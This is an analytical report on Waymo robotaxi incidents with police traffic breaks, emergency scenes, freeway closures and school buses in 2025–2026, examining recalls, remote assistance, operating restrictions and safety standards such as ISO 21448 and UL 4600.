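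On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol (CHP) officers held back traffic on northbound Interstate 280 near San Francisco. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a video filmed from the first row of waiting traffic. In it, a driverless Waymo car edges towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitates, and a patrol car swerves into the gap. Rivers adds that the Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder.

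The CHP confirmed to NBC Bay Area that several officers had used their vehicles to block the car, which then stayed behind with the other traffic. According to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*, Waymo had not answered the station's questions by the time the station published its report, and the CHP had not been in contact with the company, so there is no company account of what the ADS perceived. It is also unclear whether anyone was in the car.

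The video is better evidence of the sequence of events than of how aggressively the car drove. Richman notes in *San Francisco Waymo Tries to Pass CHP Cars Holding Back Freeway Traffic* that one widely shared copy was labeled as sped up. Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the car "tried to blow right by", which is hard to reconcile with the hesitation Potter describes. But the CHP's own account supports the claim that the car tried to pass, even if it did so slowly.

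Police signal a traffic break with flashing lights, slow weaving and the way their patrol cars occupy the lanes, so a gesture recogniser has no hand signal to classify. An ADS may treat the patrol as slow traffic with a gap beside it, which in ordinary driving is a reason to change lanes. Hogan recalls that his first traffic break confused him, but that he stayed behind the officers anyway. The drivers around him were probably also a useful clue. An ADS could use the same clue, since there is probably a reason if every car in the front row leaves a gap unused.

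The state machine would need its own events for this case. A hold would start when patrol cars with flashing lights weaved across all lanes, and would end when the cars sped up or left the lanes, or when officers waved traffic past. The hold would continue if a gap opened between two of the cars.

Waymo completed its update for manual traffic control on the same day as the traffic break. The timing is weak evidence about the update's quality, because Waymo described that recall as concerning intersections. The traffic break added to the pressure on the company. News reports listed it among the incidents behind California's later ban on Waymo's freeway driving, although the regulator's statement, as quoted in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), mentions only construction zones.

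### Police tape in Phoenix

Two weeks later, on the night of 20 November, a Waymo car crossed police tape in Phoenix while officers were investigating a crash that had seriously injured two people. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix* gives two versions of what happened. In the station's version, which is based on a video, the car drove through the tape and got stuck in the intersection. An officer then called Waymo's support line, and staff there remotely guided the car out.

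Waymo's account starts earlier, when the empty car had stopped while trying to turn right beside a police vehicle. An officer tied tape between a traffic pole and the police vehicle's rear bumper. The tape came loose and fell in front of the Waymo car, which inched forward. The officer stepped in front of the car and signalled it to stop, and it did. After the officer contacted support, the car backed up and left by another route.

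The accounts agree that the car crossed or began to cross the tape and needed help to leave, but they differ on whether the tape was still up. If it was, the car either failed to detect a barrier or detected it and did not stop. That would be a more serious mistake than creeping over fallen tape, which a hurried human driver might also do.

Waymo's more favourable version follows the same sequence as the May collision. An officer closed the road, the visible sign of the closure disappeared, and the car moved although nobody had reopened the road. A state machine for tape would keep treating the road as closed after the tape fell, at least while an officer was still working beside it. If Waymo's version is right, though, the car recognised and obeyed a hand signal at night and at close range.

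### When stopping is the wrong fallback

If an ADS can't work out what an officer wants, its standard response is to seek a minimal risk condition. Tandon and colleagues describe the usual steps: the car slows, pulls over if it can, stops and switches on its hazard lights. Stopping is meant to keep the car from driving into anything, but everyone else then has to adapt to the stopped car. They often can on an ordinary street. At an emergency scene, the car may block the only free lane when an ambulance needs it.

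In the May collision, the ADS had no reason to fall back, because it evidently judged the junction safe to enter.

Tandon and colleagues list eleven incidents or groups of incidents from 2022 to 2026. In seven of them, an automated vehicle obstructed others by stopping or standing in the wrong place. About ten robotaxis stopped at once in San Francisco's North Beach in 2023 and blocked its narrow streets. In severe weather in Austin in 2024, several cars pulled over as intended but partly blocked traffic, including a ramp. In the other four, vehicles moved when they should have stayed where they were or kept out of an area. Some, for example, drove through emergency scenes and into downed power lines. Making an ADS stop more readily would help with these four but worsen most of the seven.

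One of the four resembles the May collision. In 2022, San Francisco police stopped a driverless car that was driving at night without its headlights on. When the officer walked away, the car moved forward a little, then stopped again with its hazard lights on. It may have moved to reach a better place to stop, but it did so without the officer's permission.

The list is a useful catalogue of failures but not a representative sample. Five of the eleven entries come from one legislative hearing, and one of those, about a car that "drove away from police officers", may be a repeat of the 2022 event. Another entry describes a food-delivery robot blocking a fire engine. No entry describes an officer directing traffic by hand at a junction, so the list contains more evidence about vehicles stopping badly than about vehicles misreading signals.

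In the most serious recent entry, from Austin in 2026, a driverless car stopped in the roadway and blocked an ambulance on its way to the scene of a shooting that killed three people and sent 14 to hospital. First responders had to steer the car away by hand. Tandon and colleagues, who cite Axios, do not give the length of the delay or its effect on any patient. Because the car hit nothing, NHTSA's order would not have required a crash report, however long the delay.

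A car at such a scene has better options than stopping where it is. It could back out along the path it came in on, which it has already found clear, or mount a low kerb if no pedestrian is near. If it has to stop, it could choose a place that leaves a lane about 3.5 metres wide for a fire engine. These options all require the ADS to account for other people's needs, whereas a simple rule for minimising risk covers only collisions involving the car itself.

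### Remote assistance and its limits

A person watching the car's cameras can often understand an officer's intention when the ADS can't. Typically, the ADS or someone at the scene contacts the support centre, where an assistant looks at the images and answers a question or suggests a route. The ADS then checks any suggested route and drives it. This worked in Phoenix, but it took up an officer's time during a crash investigation.

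Every step takes time, and Tandon and colleagues point out that first responders make decisions within seconds. They also note that the arrangement gives responders more coordination work. Assistants may also be far away. When a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, the assistant who called 911 was in Novi, Michigan, according to the US accident investigator NTSB. Distance adds very little delay to the video, but an assistant 3,000 kilometres away can't walk around a parked fire engine to see what is behind it.

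The assistant may also have to check who is calling. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Emergency Crews During Deadly Dallas Explosion* (2026) describes a car that blocked responders for over three minutes at a fatal gas explosion. A remote dispatcher delayed the car's departure by asking an officer for identification. The OECD summary is AI-generated and does not separate the time spent on identification from the rest of the delay.

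It is reasonable for a support centre to ask telephone callers for identification before they send a car through a red light, but less so when they only want the car out of the way. A false request to move, like a false "stop" signal, usually does little harm, provided that the ADS still checks its path and the assistant can see the scene. The centre could therefore let anyone at an evident emergency ask the car to clear the road, and check identity only for riskier instructions.

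An automated vehicle must be able to carry out police commands as well as understand them. During a grass fire beside Interstate 280 in August 2025, the California Highway Patrol (CHP) directed traffic to reverse on the freeway. According to Machine Herald (2026), an automated news site that summarised TechCrunch's reporting, a Waymo car couldn't do this. A remote assistant called 911, and a CHP officer spent about 30 minutes moving the car to a park-and-ride lot. The assistant evidently had no way to make the car follow the human drivers around it. Reversing along a freeway is normally illegal and dangerous, so developers have good reason to prevent it, but a car that can never do it may be trapped near a fire.

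The same summary includes a Waymo car that drove into an active crime scene in Atlanta in February 2026 before a first responder disengaged it. In Nashville in March, an officer drove a stalled robotaxi out of an intersection. Taking manual control is thus the last fallback after the ADS and the remote assistant. It takes an officer away from other work and requires officers to know how to do it.

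### The San Francisco power outage

Police1 reports that driverless cars stopped at dark traffic lights and in the middle of intersections during a major power outage in San Francisco in December 2025. Tandon and colleagues mention an outage in which human drivers had to swerve around the stopped vehicles.

Such an outage can overwhelm a support centre that is more than adequate on a normal day. Suppose 500 cars share 20 assistants, and each request takes 30 seconds of an assistant's time. If each car asks for help once every five hours, the centre receives fewer than two requests a minute, and on average less than one assistant is busy. Suppose the lights then go out and each car needs help after every five minutes of driving. The assistants can answer 40 requests a minute, so they take 12.5 minutes to serve all 500 cars once. Each car therefore drives for 5 minutes and stands still for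 7.5. At any moment, about 300 of the 500 cars are waiting for an answer, some of them in intersections.

With these numbers, keeping up with demand would take about 45 assistants, more than twice the current number. Reducing the number of requests is cheaper than hiring. If each car needed help only once every half hour, 20 assistants would be enough. A rule for dark junctions that the ADS can apply by itself would achieve most of this reduction, and an assistant could confirm a closure once on behalf of all the cars approaching it. The calculation is optimistic because it treats each car as independent, when one stopped car can block several others.

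During an outage, police officers also direct traffic at the busiest dark junctions. An ADS that treats a dark junction as a four-way stop would be following the right rule in most of the city, except where an officer is directing traffic. Remote assistants would therefore be busiest when the cars most need someone to interpret hand signals.

### Reviews and successful encounters

TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, has reviewed Waymo's protocols for first responders. Such a review can show whether a company has an emergency telephone line, trains its staff and tells police how to move a car, but not how an ADS will react to a particular wave from an officer. A company with good protocols can still have incidents like the three-minute delay in Dallas.

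Officers do direct driverless cars successfully, even in some of the failures described here. The car in the May collision stopped when an officer told it to. The car in Phoenix also stopped for an officer, according to Waymo, and the car in the left-turn video reversed when an officer approached. None of the records includes a car that an officer waved through a red light, which is harder to obey safely than a command to stop.

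Successful encounters rarely make the news. The video of the traffic break had more than 3.3 million views within a week, while a video of a Waymo car waiting behind a patrol car would have attracted few. Some errors also go unnoticed, for example when a car ignores an officer's signal but the crossing road is empty. Published incidents therefore overstate some problems and miss others, and nobody can calculate the net effect from them alone.

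### Why the number of encounters matters

One known collision could mean a very low failure rate or a worrying one, depending on how often the cars encounter police directing traffic. Suppose 4,500 cars each do so once every two months, for a total of 27,000 encounters a year. One collision a year is then a rate of one in 27,000. If each car has such an encounter only once every two years, the rate is one in 2,250. As with the towed pickup, either figure has a wide margin of error because it is based on a single event.

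A comparison with human drivers would need the same figures for them. Human drivers also misread officers, creep forward too early and try to get round roadblocks, but police don't record most of these mistakes.

The total also doesn't show that some encounters are harder than others. If the car loses sight of the officer in 2% of encounters, only about 20 of 1,000 error-free encounters test whether it remembers a command. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, the error rate in those cases could still be as high as 14%. A developer who reported only the 1,000 successes could truthfully claim an upper limit of 0.3% on the error rate across all encounters, even if the car still had the fault that caused the May collision.

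Reviewers could use police dispatch records and permits for street events to list when and where officers directed traffic, without relying on what a company's software had recognised. They could then compare this list with the cars' positions to find the relevant recordings, and check each one for what the officer signalled, whether the signal stayed visible to the car, and what the car did.

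## Software updates and whether they held in service

Recordings of officers directing traffic improve an ADS only if the developer then changes the software and the change also works at other junctions. Waymo has disclosed enough dates to trace its repairs of two other faults from the first incidents to the months after an update. Its cars had driven into closed freeway lanes and passed stopped school buses. Both faults involve a temporary instruction that overrides the usual rules, much as an officer's signal does, and both kinds of incident happened again after the update.

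### The repair cycle

A repair usually goes through these steps:

1. Something draws attention to an encounter, such as hard braking, a request for remote assistance, a police citation or a high novelty score.
2. Engineers search the fleet's recordings for similar encounters, because a single example rarely shows which details matter.
3. People label the examples and decide what the car should have done.
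4. Engineers retrain the affected model on the old and new data together, or change a rule in the planner.
5. They test for regressions, which are failures in scenes that the previous version handled well.
6. They release the new version to part of the fleet, then to the rest.
7. They watch for the old failure and for new ones.

Labelling can decide whether the rest of the cycle works. If a car drives through a gap in a row of traffic cones, the perception model may have labelled every cone correctly while the planner treated them as separate obstacles with enough room between them. Thousands more labelled cones would not correct this unless the labels also recorded that the row closes the lane behind it.

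The last step takes longer than companies or regulators might like. By the rule of three, if a fault used to cause 1.5 incidents a week, two weeks without an incident are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate has fallen. To conclude that it has fallen by 90%, the developer needs 20 weeks without one. The cars must drive as much as before during that time, in similar conditions.

### Finding scenes worth labelling

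Greer and Trivedi's 2024 method compares new scenes with the labelled ones using language embeddings, which are lists of numbers from a model trained on captioned pictures. Scenes that people would describe in similar words get similar numbers. The link to language also makes it possible to describe what sets a new scene apart in words that an engineer can use to search for more examples.

Waymo later combined automatic rules with a language-model search to collect the rare scenes in WOD-E2E. The rules picked out about one mile in 930 for people to review. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the fleet drives 2 million miles a week. At the same selection rate, reviewers would receive about 2,150 miles of recordings a week, or 108 hours at an average of 20 mph, which three full-time reviewers could watch in full. A company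 can therefore tolerate far more false alarms at this stage than a moving car can. The greater danger is that no rule or detector picks out a rare scene at all.

A detector with a fixed idea of what is normal has another drawback. It keeps flagging the same novelty, so hundreds of e-scooters can bury one recording of an officer. To avoid this, a detector that works on a continuous stream of data can update its idea of normal. In a very simple version, the detector keeps a running average m of the features of past scenes and measures how far each new scene x lies from it. After each scene, it moves the average a little:

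m ← (1 − a)m + ax

If the same kind of scene x comes up repeatedly, its distance from the average is multiplied by 1 − a each time. With a = 0.05, the distance halves after 14 encounters. Ordinary traffic between encounters would pull the average back, so a practical detector needs a separate average for each kind of scene.

The detector stops flagging a scene it has encountered often, which is useful for choosing what to label but could be dangerous in a moving car, because the driving model has learned nothing from those 14 encounters until engineers retrain it. If a fleet kept driving into closed lanes, such a detector would gradually stop flagging them. A developer who uses the same detector for both purposes should therefore keep a separate record of which scenes the current software has passed in testing, and silence the onboard alarm only for those.

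Novelty scores also help little when the road is familiar but the software has changed. Waymo attributes its trouble with school buses to a software change.

### Closed freeway lanes, April to November 2026

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones, one on the 11th and five on the 19th. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the company's chronology. On 20 April, Waymo's field safety committee began reviewing the events, and it restricted freeway driving until the company had put "operational mitigations" in place, including better awareness of freeway closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again.

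Waymo said the May entries happened because the ADS had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards (a planning fault), had failed to recognise the construction zone (a perception fault), or both. Waymo did not specify in its filing which applied to each of the seven cars. Elliot Slade, a passenger in a Waymo car in May, told reporters that it sped up among construction signs and flashing lights, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. His account is a frightened passenger's memory, but it is consistent with either cause.

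The repair addressed both causes. The new software was supposed to recognise freeway construction zones better, rank them above other freeway hazards and slow the car down if it might already be inside one. Waymo also improved how the cars respond to emergency vehicles in these zones, identified planned closures better and gave remote assistants more ways to help. It began updating the 3,871 affected vehicles on 16 June, began returning to freeways on 25 June and finished the update on 29 June. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) dates the return to July, which fits a gradual return.

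Rivers, citing the documents for the next recall, 26E086, reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. These probably include the incident on 5 November when three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, described in The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. On 6 November, Waymo made a change to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Wilkins calls it a software update, but the wording suggests that Waymo limited where the cars drove rather than improving their ability to recognise closures. Three days later, three cars entered coned-off lanes.

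| Measure | In place by | Next entry listed | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational mitigations | 18 May at the latest, if they were complete | 18 May | Under 4 weeks |
| Software update | 29 June | 1 October or later | At least 13 weeks |
| Change to reduce exposure | 6 November | 9 November | 3 days |

On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, for both testing and passenger service. The DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, and noted that the November incidents followed corrective action for similar ones in May. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its corrections work. Waymo also suspended freeway driving in its other markets. On 19 November it filed recall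 26E086 for 4,488 vehicles, and its only remedy so far is to keep them off freeways.

The 24 entries represent fewer than 24 independent failures. All 13 in the spring happened on three dates, and at least six of the 11 in the autumn probably happened on two dates. Cars with identical software that reach the same closure on the same night tend to make the same mistake, as the two cars in Phoenix did with the towed pickup. The total may also be incomplete, since Waymo wrote that its committee imposed the May restriction after considering "these and other events".

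Waymo's view is much milder. It told Reuters that the recall concerned "unusual circumstances", and Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, quotes the company as calling the episodes "largely isolated incidents". Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane entries in the autumn, and it described the November recalls as standard steps in refining its technology. "Isolated" is defensible if it means that a few closures account for most of the entries, but it is harder to defend as a description of a fault that came back after three measures in seven months.

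### Stopped school buses before and after the update

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm. Waymo told NHTSA in a December 2025 filing that its cars had violated this rule after a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the ADS predicted other road users' intentions. After the release, the feature that keeps the cars from blocking priority vehicles could detect that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would drive on to clear the road.

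This was a regression, since the blocking feature had existed before without causing this behaviour. The bus, the lights and the law were all familiar, but a change in prediction altered how the planner responded to them. A set of test scenes can easily miss such an interaction. If the new version passed all 300 replayed encounters with stopped buses, it could still fail in up to 1% of encounters, by the rule of three. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes a statement by Mauricio Peña, Waymo's safety chief, that refers to "thousands" of school-bus encounters a week. At 2,000 a week, a 1% failure rate would mean 20 violations a week. To lower that limit to one a week, the new version would have to pass 6,000 test encounters in a row.

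The filing also contains unusually exact dates for the repair cycle:

| Date in 2025 | Step |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the August release broadly |
| 22 September | Field monitoring picks up the first known case |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such events and find the cause |
| 30 October | The field safety committee approves an update outside the normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo updates all 3,067 affected vehicles in stages |
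| 2 December | The safety board decides on a recall |

The repair took eight weeks from the first known case until the last car was updated, including less than three weeks after the committee's decision. Waymo attributed 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November to this fault and reported no collisions. The new software no longer prioritizes getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus.

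Violations continued. Austin's school district had counted 19 by early December, and The Robot Report reports that five of them came after Waymo had assured the district of a software fix. By late January 2026 the Austin count was 23, according to Blad, and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether the remedy was adequate. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, the agency wrote that "a majority of incidents" came after the remedy date.

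A majority of incidents after the update does not imply that the rate went up. The fault had been widespread for only about two months before the update, but almost a year had passed since the update when NHTSA opened the query. For example, if 12 incidents occurred in the eight weeks before an update and 13 in the sixteen weeks after it, most would have come after the update even though the rate fell by roughly half.

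Violations in Austin do seem to have fallen. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses* (2025) gives an average of 1.5 violations a week up to 20 November and reports that the district released its videos on 1 December, after the 20th citation. If the district counted the same way throughout, only three more followed by 23 January. At the old rate, allowing two weeks for the winter holiday, there would have been about eight, and the chance of three or fewer would have been about 3%. So the update probably helped in Austin, but it did not end the violations.

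Waymo said in November 2026 that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). If that covers April to early November, it includes about 21 school weeks, which would put the rate below 0.15 a week, about 90% lower than the earlier rate in Austin alone. This is the best evidence that any of these repairs eventually held. But it is the company's own claim, and it counts only violations that a camera or police officer recorded and that led to a citation. Waymo also credited "significant improvements" in behaviour without dating them, so later changes, rather than the November update, may explain the fall.

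### Why the incidents came back

An incident can recur after a repair for several reasons, and these call for different responses. The developer may have fixed too narrow a version of the problem, or the later incidents may have had another cause. The cars may also have driven more, or people may have become better at noticing incidents.

A narrow fix explains the freeway entries well. The April measures concerned planned and announced closures, and in May the cars drove between cones that marked off a lane. The June software was supposed to recognise construction zones in general, yet the cars that entered on 9 November again drove into lanes marked with cones. The update may have worked for layouts similar to those in the spring recordings and failed when the cones stood differently. Koopman's heavy-tail argument depends on how far a fix generalises, and the June update apparently did not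 extend to every ordinary cone closure.

The June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation ADS, while the November recall also covered the sixth. If sixth-generation cars made some of the later entries, another possible cause is that a repair developed for the older system may not have worked on the newer one. The fault descriptions also differ slightly. In June, Waymo blamed wrong priorities, poor recognition, or both, while the November description that Wilkins quotes mentions only "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. The June update may have corrected the priorities and left part of the recognition problem in place, but the difference in wording is weak evidence for that.

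The evidence that there were several causes is much stronger for the school buses. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025), the Atlanta schools' six cases began in May 2025, three months before the software release that Waymo blamed. The incident that led NHTSA to investigate also doesn't look like the fault in the recall. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes a car that came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus, passed in front of it near children who were getting off, and turned left around it. A car can make that mistake without its software determining that it is blocking the bus. Because this car approached from the side, its software may not have treated the lights and stop arm as applying to its path.

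The counts also suggest that a repair could have removed one cause completely and still left a good part of the problem. By early December 2025, the two districts had together recorded 25 violations, and Waymo attributed 12 citations to the August release. The remaining 13 or more may include violations without a citation and a few by cars that had not yet received the update, since the last of the 12 citations dates from 14 November and the rollout ended on 17 November.

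More driving contributed to the number of incidents. Waymo's freeway service in California was only about a year old in November 2026, and the company had expanded its California service area in August. There were 13 freeway entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. If freeway mileage had doubled between those periods, the rate per mile would have fallen by about 60%. Waymo could then fairly say that the update had improved matters, and the DMV could just as fairly say that cars were still driving into places where people work. A complete repair would have prevented these incidents however much the cars drove.

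Better reporting is the weakest explanation for the entries into closed freeway lanes. A car that enters a closed lane without hitting anything does not trigger a federal crash report, so these counts depend heavily on Waymo's own monitoring, which presumably became more thorough after the June recall. That could raise the autumn count relative to the spring one, but it can't explain why the cars entered the lanes. Reporting could have a larger effect on the school bus counts, because districts and the press began to look for violations after a television station broadcast one in September 2025. But the violations recorded by cameras on Austin's buses became rarer after the update, when attention was greatest.

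In December 2025, Waymo said it believed that the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal. Human drivers also pass stopped buses, and the safety board considered how often they do so before deciding on the recall. Comparing the two requires knowing how many buses Waymo's cars encountered, a number NHTSA requested for every vehicle. It also requires a consistent definition of an encounter, because meeting a moving bus should not count as a success.

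### Narrowing the ODD instead of retraining

While engineers work on a repair, the company can remove the situation from the ODD. Waymo did this with freeways three times in 2026, if the November suspension counts as one measure. The restriction is far quicker than the software:

| Problem | Restriction | Software remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Construction zones, May 2026 | The day after the Bay Area entries | Complete after 6 weeks |
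| Flooded roads, April 2026 | In all vehicles by 20 April | Still in development when Waymo filed the recall |
| Stopped school buses, 2025 | None during school hours | Complete 8 weeks after the first known case |
| Closed lanes, autumn 2026 | Partial on 6 November, then a full suspension | Still in development in late November |

The flooding recall concerned cars that might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane on a faster road, as Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) dates the San Antonio incident that led to the recall to 20 April. Every affected vehicle had new weather limits and updated maps by the end of that day, according to NHTSA's recall acknowledgement (2026). A retrained model could not have passed its tests that quickly.

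Updates released quickly did not always work. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets, which suggests that the first limits were too loose. The partial freeway measure of 6 November lasted three days. A rule such as "avoid closed lanes" works only if somebody knows in advance where the closures are or the car recognises them on arrival, which the cars had failed to do. The cruder rule "stay off freeways" is much more reliable because it needs only a map.

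A crude rule also has greater drawbacks. Freeway service had been available in five of Waymo's operating areas, and Koopman told the New York Times, in remarks that WFTV reproduces, that losing it is "a real problem for the airport business". A 15-mile trip takes 15 minutes at 60 mph and 36 minutes at 25 mph, so a car confined to city streets can make fewer than half as many such trips in a day. Passengers' trips take longer and may cost more. Safety may also suffer if some passengers switch to human drivers who crash more often.

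Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, a little over eight hours on each school day. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered its software fixes sufficient and refused to suspend service. The suspension would have prevented the three school bus violations that Austin added by late January, assuming they happened within those hours. Nobody was hurt, and the suspension would have taken the cars off the road during some of the busiest hours of the day. But Waymo had at most a few weeks of evidence that the update worked when it refused, and pausing service near bus stops for a month or two would have been a moderate burden to accept while finding out.

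A restriction doesn't make the ADS more capable. It can also slow the repair, because cars that stay off freeways record no new freeway closures. Waymo still collects some of this data by testing on freeways with human specialists behind the wheel. Retraining can remove the weakness, and some repairs seem to last. CBS News' *Waymo recalls roughly 1,200 self-driving vehicles prone to hitting road barriers* reports that Waymo's cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers in 16 reported collisions between 2022 and 2024, and that the company had updated the whole fleet by 26 December 2024. NHTSA later closed its investigation without further action, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*. Closing the investigation doesn't prove that the collisions stopped. This weakness was also easier to repair than trouble with construction zones, because a gate stays in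 one place and looks much the same every day.

Restricting where and when cars drive works for problems with a predictable place, time or weather, such as freeways, school hours and storms. An operator can also keep its cars away from a stadium when it knows that police will be directing the crowds. It can't do the same for an officer who steps into a junction after a crash, or for a new type of vehicle that may turn up on any street, so in those cases the developer has to rely on the software and on remote assistance. Waymo finished its update for officers' signals on 6 November 2026, and it will take a long time to learn whether the update holds. If the old software caused one collision a year, there would be a 92% chance of a month without a collision even with no update.

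## What standards and laws ask of developers

Standards and laws mostly let the developer decide how much evidence is enough to trust an update. The main safety standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. They describe how to search for unseen cases and what to do after finding one. Laws deal more with permits, reports and the duty to obey the police. In the United States, developers must also recall software with a safety defect, whichever standards they followed.

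### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

A car can cause harm even when every part works as designed. ISO 21448, a standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers this problem (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022). It applies, for example, when the camera works but the software has no category for an e-scooter. A broken camera falls under another standard, ISO 26262.

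The standard distinguishes two sources of such problems. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in the developer's description of the task. ISO's example is a specification that leaves out an uncommon road sign, and a label set without e-scooters has a similar gap. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a sensor's range. Either can remain harmless until a triggering condition occurs. In the May collision in Austin, that condition was probably the cross traffic that hid the officer.

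ISO 21448 also divides scenarios into four areas, illustrated here with this report's two cases:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | An officer stops the car, which waits correctly | Engineers have found that the car forgets a hidden officer's command |
| **Unknown** | A parade float that nobody considered, which the car passes safely | The car forgets the command, but nobody has discovered this yet |

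The developer tries to shrink the known hazardous area by changing the design or restricting the system's use. For the unknown hazardous area, the developer has to search for new cases and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. A scenario's place in the table depends on the software as well as the road. Stopped school buses were familiar to Waymo, but its August 2025 release made some encounters with them hazardous without the company realizing it at first.

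ISO sets no universal limit on the remaining risk. The developer chooses an acceptance criterion, such as one accident per X kilometres, and a validation target, such as Y hours of driving without hazardous behaviour. X and Y are placeholders in ISO's text.

The 2022 edition added a clause on what developers should observe after release and how they should evaluate and resolve the problems they find. The standard also covers remote assistance if it can create a hazard, for example when an assistant wrongly confirms that traffic in a lane may go.

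### Data and monitoring duties for AI components

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends both older standards to AI components. For each project, the developer has to write an assurance argument, which explains with evidence why the AI component is safe enough. According to ISO, "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" that would ensure an acceptably low risk, because AI has so many uses and changes so fast.

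This document gives a dataset its own life cycle, from safety analysis and requirements through design and collection to verification, validation and maintenance. In the safety analysis, developers would consider whether including police officers in the "pedestrian" class could cause harm. Verification normally checks that the data meet the requirements, and validation that the requirements suit the actual task. For example, a collection of 5,000 correctly labelled e-scooters could pass verification but fail validation if every one was recorded on a summer afternoon.

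After release, the developer collects field data, evaluates the risk and takes countermeasures, which can include retraining the component, then validating and approving it again. ISO/PAS 8800 also provides for periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument, which matters because new vehicle types can make the argument outdated before any crash occurs.

### ISO/TS 5083 and UL 4600

ISO/TS 5083 applies these ideas to a complete automated driving system. BSI published the British edition in 2025 as *Road vehicles. Safety for automated driving systems. Design, verification and validation*. The technical specification gives guidance on design, testing and the period after deployment for systems that do the whole driving task within a defined set of operating conditions, including those that need a person to take over on request. BSI notes that the specification exempts any system, or part of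 one, that was in operation or under development before publication, so developers with robotaxis already on the road in early 2025 could consider those systems exempt.

UL 4600, an American standard that Koopman helped to write, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument like the one in ISO/PAS 8800 but for the whole product. It treats surprises and a changing environment as normal parts of operation. Developers use safety performance indicators to check whether the assumptions in the safety case still hold. For example, if the safety case assumes that the ADS loses track of a directing officer in at most one encounter in 1,000, the developer can measure that rate and revise the argument if it exceeds that limit, even if no collision has occurred.

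### Worked example: a new rental vehicle

Suppose a company plans to rent out 300 covered electric three-wheelers in a city where a robotaxi fleet operates. They carry one person each, use the cycle paths and travel at up to 25 km/h. The robotaxis' label set has no category for them. The developer's work under the two ISO documents could look like this:

| Step | Work | Relevant clauses |
|---|---|---|
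| 1 | Learn of the vehicle from a city permit or the fleet's recordings | ISO 21448, clause 13 |
| 2 | Work out what the ADS could get wrong and under which conditions | ISO 21448, clauses 6 and 7 |
| 3 | Restrict driving near the vehicle | ISO 21448, clause 8 |
| 4 | Specify, collect and check new training data | ISO/PAS 8800, clause 11 |
| 5 | Retrain the model and test it on old and new scenes | ISO/PAS 8800, clauses 12 and 14 |
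| 6 | Revise the assurance argument and decide on release | ISO/PAS 8800, clause 8; ISO 21448, clause 12 |
| 7 | Continue to monitor the vehicle in service | ISO 21448, clause 13; ISO/PAS 8800, clause 14 |

In step 2, engineers might find that the ADS treats a stationary three-wheeler as a rubbish bin. The triggering condition is the rider setting off from the kerb, and the hazardous behaviour is a robotaxi turning across the rider's path. Until the new software is ready, the robotaxis could wait whenever a small unidentified object might reach the crossing before the robotaxis clear it.

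The acceptance criterion is harder to set, because no accident statistics exist for a vehicle that arrived last week. The developer could borrow a figure from bicycles or e-scooters. Suppose that figure allows one dangerous misprediction per 10,000 encounters. By the rule of three, the new version then needs 30,000 independent encounters with no dangerous mispredictions. If the fleet has 400 encounters a day, that takes at least 75 days. The restriction can stay in place while engineers compare the software's predictions with the three-wheelers' actual movements. These comparisons don't test the turn itself, so the developer also needs closed-loop tests before it lifts the restriction.

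Retraining also has legal consequences in some countries. Under a document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, a retrained model counts as a new system version that needs new validation and a controlled update under UN Regulation 156.

Step 1 is the weak point, because the monitoring a standard requires can still miss an unfamiliar vehicle. If nobody reads the city's permits and the ADS labels every three-wheeler as a cyclist with high confidence, the later steps may not begin until something goes wrong.

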